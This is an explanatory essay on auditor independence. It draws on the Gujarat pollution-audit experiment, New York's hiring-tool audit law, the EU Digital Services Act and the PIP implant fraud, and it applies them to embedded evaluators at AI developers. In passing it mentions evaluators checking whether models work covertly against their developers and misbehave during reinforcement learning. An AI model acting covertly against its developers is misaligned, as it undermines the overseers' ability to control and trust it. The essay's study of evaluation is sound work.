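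*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when an independent check found that it was above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

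The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
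3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, which would bring the rate from 29% to around 6%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Accurate reports put those plants at the most risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

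Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This is strong evidence against relying on accreditation alone. Accreditation works mainly by keeping bad auditors out, but how truthfully these certified auditors reported depended on the terms they worked under.

The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment does not show that payment matters on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip samples, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could accept a bribe. They also warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries.

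Duflo and colleagues also cite some evidence from finance, a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### How much of this applies to AI?

A second laboratory can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney ten days later, and a similar check would work for the CV-screening software. A regulator could choose the vendor's auditor at random, fix the fee, and have a university repeat one test in five. If the auditor reported an age gap of 4% and the university found 15% in the same version, the regulator would want to know why. But Gujarat's auditors measured against existing legal limits, and hiring software still has no agreed measure or limit for the age gap.

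For the most capable models, there is often no reliable second measurement to check an auditor's result against. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Paying evaluators a bonus for accuracy would require knowing the correct answer, and paying them a bonus for agreeing with each other would reward conventional opinions.

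Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine task. A lottery among the few organisations that can test a leading AI model might send computer security specialists to assess biological risks.

Another difference is that the auditors in Gujarat often took no measurements at all, whereas AI evaluators generally run the tests they describe. A developer is more likely to influence an evaluation by leaving questions out of the contract, withholding models from the evaluator or restricting what evidence the evaluator can publish. Paying evaluators from a central pool would leave the developer in control of all three. The Gujarat reforms are therefore a good model for auditing hiring software, but only part of an answer for the most capable models.

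### What happened when laws required audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor beyond the fee.

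The audit compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not cover age, so the CV-screening vendor could complete the process without anyone checking for the gap that affects older nurses. The audit also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, as long as it does not break other discrimination laws.

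Few employers have published audits or applicant notices under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A job applicant therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has interpreted the law in its own favour or is breaking it.

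The city did not do much better at telling them apart. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Strict rules on who may audit make little difference if a company can decide that it needs no audit and the regulator rarely checks.

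The EU's Digital Services Act closes that escape route. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each to undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, but the law restricts the relationship:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not do so in the following 12.
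- An auditor can serve the same platform for at most ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

A platform must publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information if it sends the full version to the authorities. If the result is not fully positive, the platform must also explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. The first reports came out in late 2024.

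It is hard for the auditor to decide what standard to apply. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce certain risks to society by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but doesn't define these terms numerically, and the platform supplies the auditor with the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, followed an investigation opened almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits did not prompt that investigation. They may still have prompted companies to fix other problems, but no experiment like Gujarat's shows how many.

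### A notified body and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which audited its quality system for years. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French public inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

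Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other patients.

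A woman who checked her implants for the CE marking would have been wrongly reassured. The case shows that official designation does not guarantee a competent check, but it is weaker evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. An auditor chosen at random could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and read only the documents PIP chose to show. The case mainly supports the surprise checks used in the Gujarat experiment. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

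### The terms of embedded evaluation

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The agreements that followed differ widely.

Six people from METR now work at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators.

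OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research looks for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR examines misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining the inside of models, helps monitor and debug training. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

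| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, without a fixed end | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What it may publish | Its risk assessments | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | A report on released models only |
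| What the company may do | Require redactions, but not block a report | Request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Request redactions of non-public information |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned from talking to staff, unless it can establish the fact independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this requirement and concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, although he thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this right to describe the conditions of its work is essential.

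A company's right to redact a review can matter more than its right to block it. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October under older terms that let the company block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. It heavily redacted METR's later assessment of AI's effect on research speed, for which it had given more access, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

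#### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, though it has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would make up about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the specialist unit that does the evaluations might not survive without it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess.

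METR has traditionally relied on donations and has not charged AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a place to work.

An unpaid evaluator can still have reasons to stay on good terms with the company it assesses. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. The two organisations also intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. As protections, Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

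Goodfire has a different problem, which is that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it hardly counts as an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics considered the evaluators' access at OpenAI too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access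 is not comparable to an employee's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

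Korbak gave a different account. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports a letter in which the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

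OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not publicly describe what each person had done. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have wanted Korbak to talk to METR and still have had rules about what he could share and how. Without seeing the messages, an outsider cannot tell whether he broke a reasonable rule or whether the company punished him for being too candid.

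The uncertainty is itself a problem for evaluators. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring system failed last month and considers mentioning it to someone from Apollo over lunch. If the engineer is not on the list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. This rule at least makes clear what is allowed, but the engineer who most needs to speak in confidence would be the least likely to come forward. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

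### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with friendships that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges fears that the arrangement could help Anthropic avoid real oversight, because the public may believe that such oversight already exists.

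Much of this is correct. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, and a bank examiner with government powers can do far more. But METR's published work does not read like the work of an auditor controlled by its client. In a May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey was also too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion.

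METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Nobody outside the company could have found the miscounted answer without access to the material, and a company that wanted only praise would have preferred a different reviewer. This example can't show how many other mistakes METR missed.

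An imperfect audit is therefore usually better than none if its readers know what the auditor could see. The danger of false assurance is greatest when the person relying on the audit never sees those details. METR puts its terms and redactions at the top of its reports. By contrast, a hospital that reads "independently audited" in the CV-screening vendor's brochure can't tell from it who chose the auditor, what the auditor tested or how many earlier reports the vendor threw away. A regulator could require vendors to publish those facts wherever they advertise an audit, which would cost very little.

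### Which remedies would help?

Pooled funding would remove evaluators' fear of losing a fee. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund would pay evaluators at a fixed rate. That rate would have to cover the cost of a proper evaluation, unlike the fees that plants paid auditors in Gujarat. The fund would need independent managers, since companies that ran it together could still favour lenient evaluators. Developers would also still control access to their models unless the law gave evaluators a right to it.

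Having a public body appoint the auditor goes further, because it takes the choice away from the company. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, after reviewing the experts' contracts with developers from at least the previous 12 months. For hiring software, a market surveillance authority could choose an auditor by lot and have a second one repeat some of the tests. This is the closest match to the Gujarat reforms, and the tests are cheap enough to make it practical. However, a government may choose someone incompetent or friendly to industry, or may lack the money to pay for good auditors.

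A law can easily require auditors to rotate, but making rotation useful is harder. Gujarat already had a three-year limit on how long an auditor could serve a client when 29% of its audits were false. An auditor who expects to leave one client still wants a reputation for leniency to attract the next. Because AI evaluation is a small field, rotation could also replace a team that has just learned how a developer's systems work with a team that has to start again. Moving individual evaluators between companies, as the AI Office has suggested, would lose less knowledge.

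Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when an evaluator expects a developer to hire them or buy their company, which gives them much more at stake than a fee. The 12-month limits in the Digital Services Act cover sales of other services before and after an audit. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long ban on moving to a developer could discourage experts from becoming evaluators, so a regulator might do better to start with a one-year ban and see whether people still apply.

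Legal protection matters most for testers nobody has appointed. A researcher who runs paired CVs through an ordinary account may be breaking the vendor's terms of use, and a threat of legal action could stop the work. The ban on retaliation in the EU's Code of Practice doesn't bind vendors of hiring software.

Employees who report dangers need protection too. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of these reports. Lawmakers who want embedded evaluation to work could add them, or at least those that the company has admitted and bound to confidentiality.
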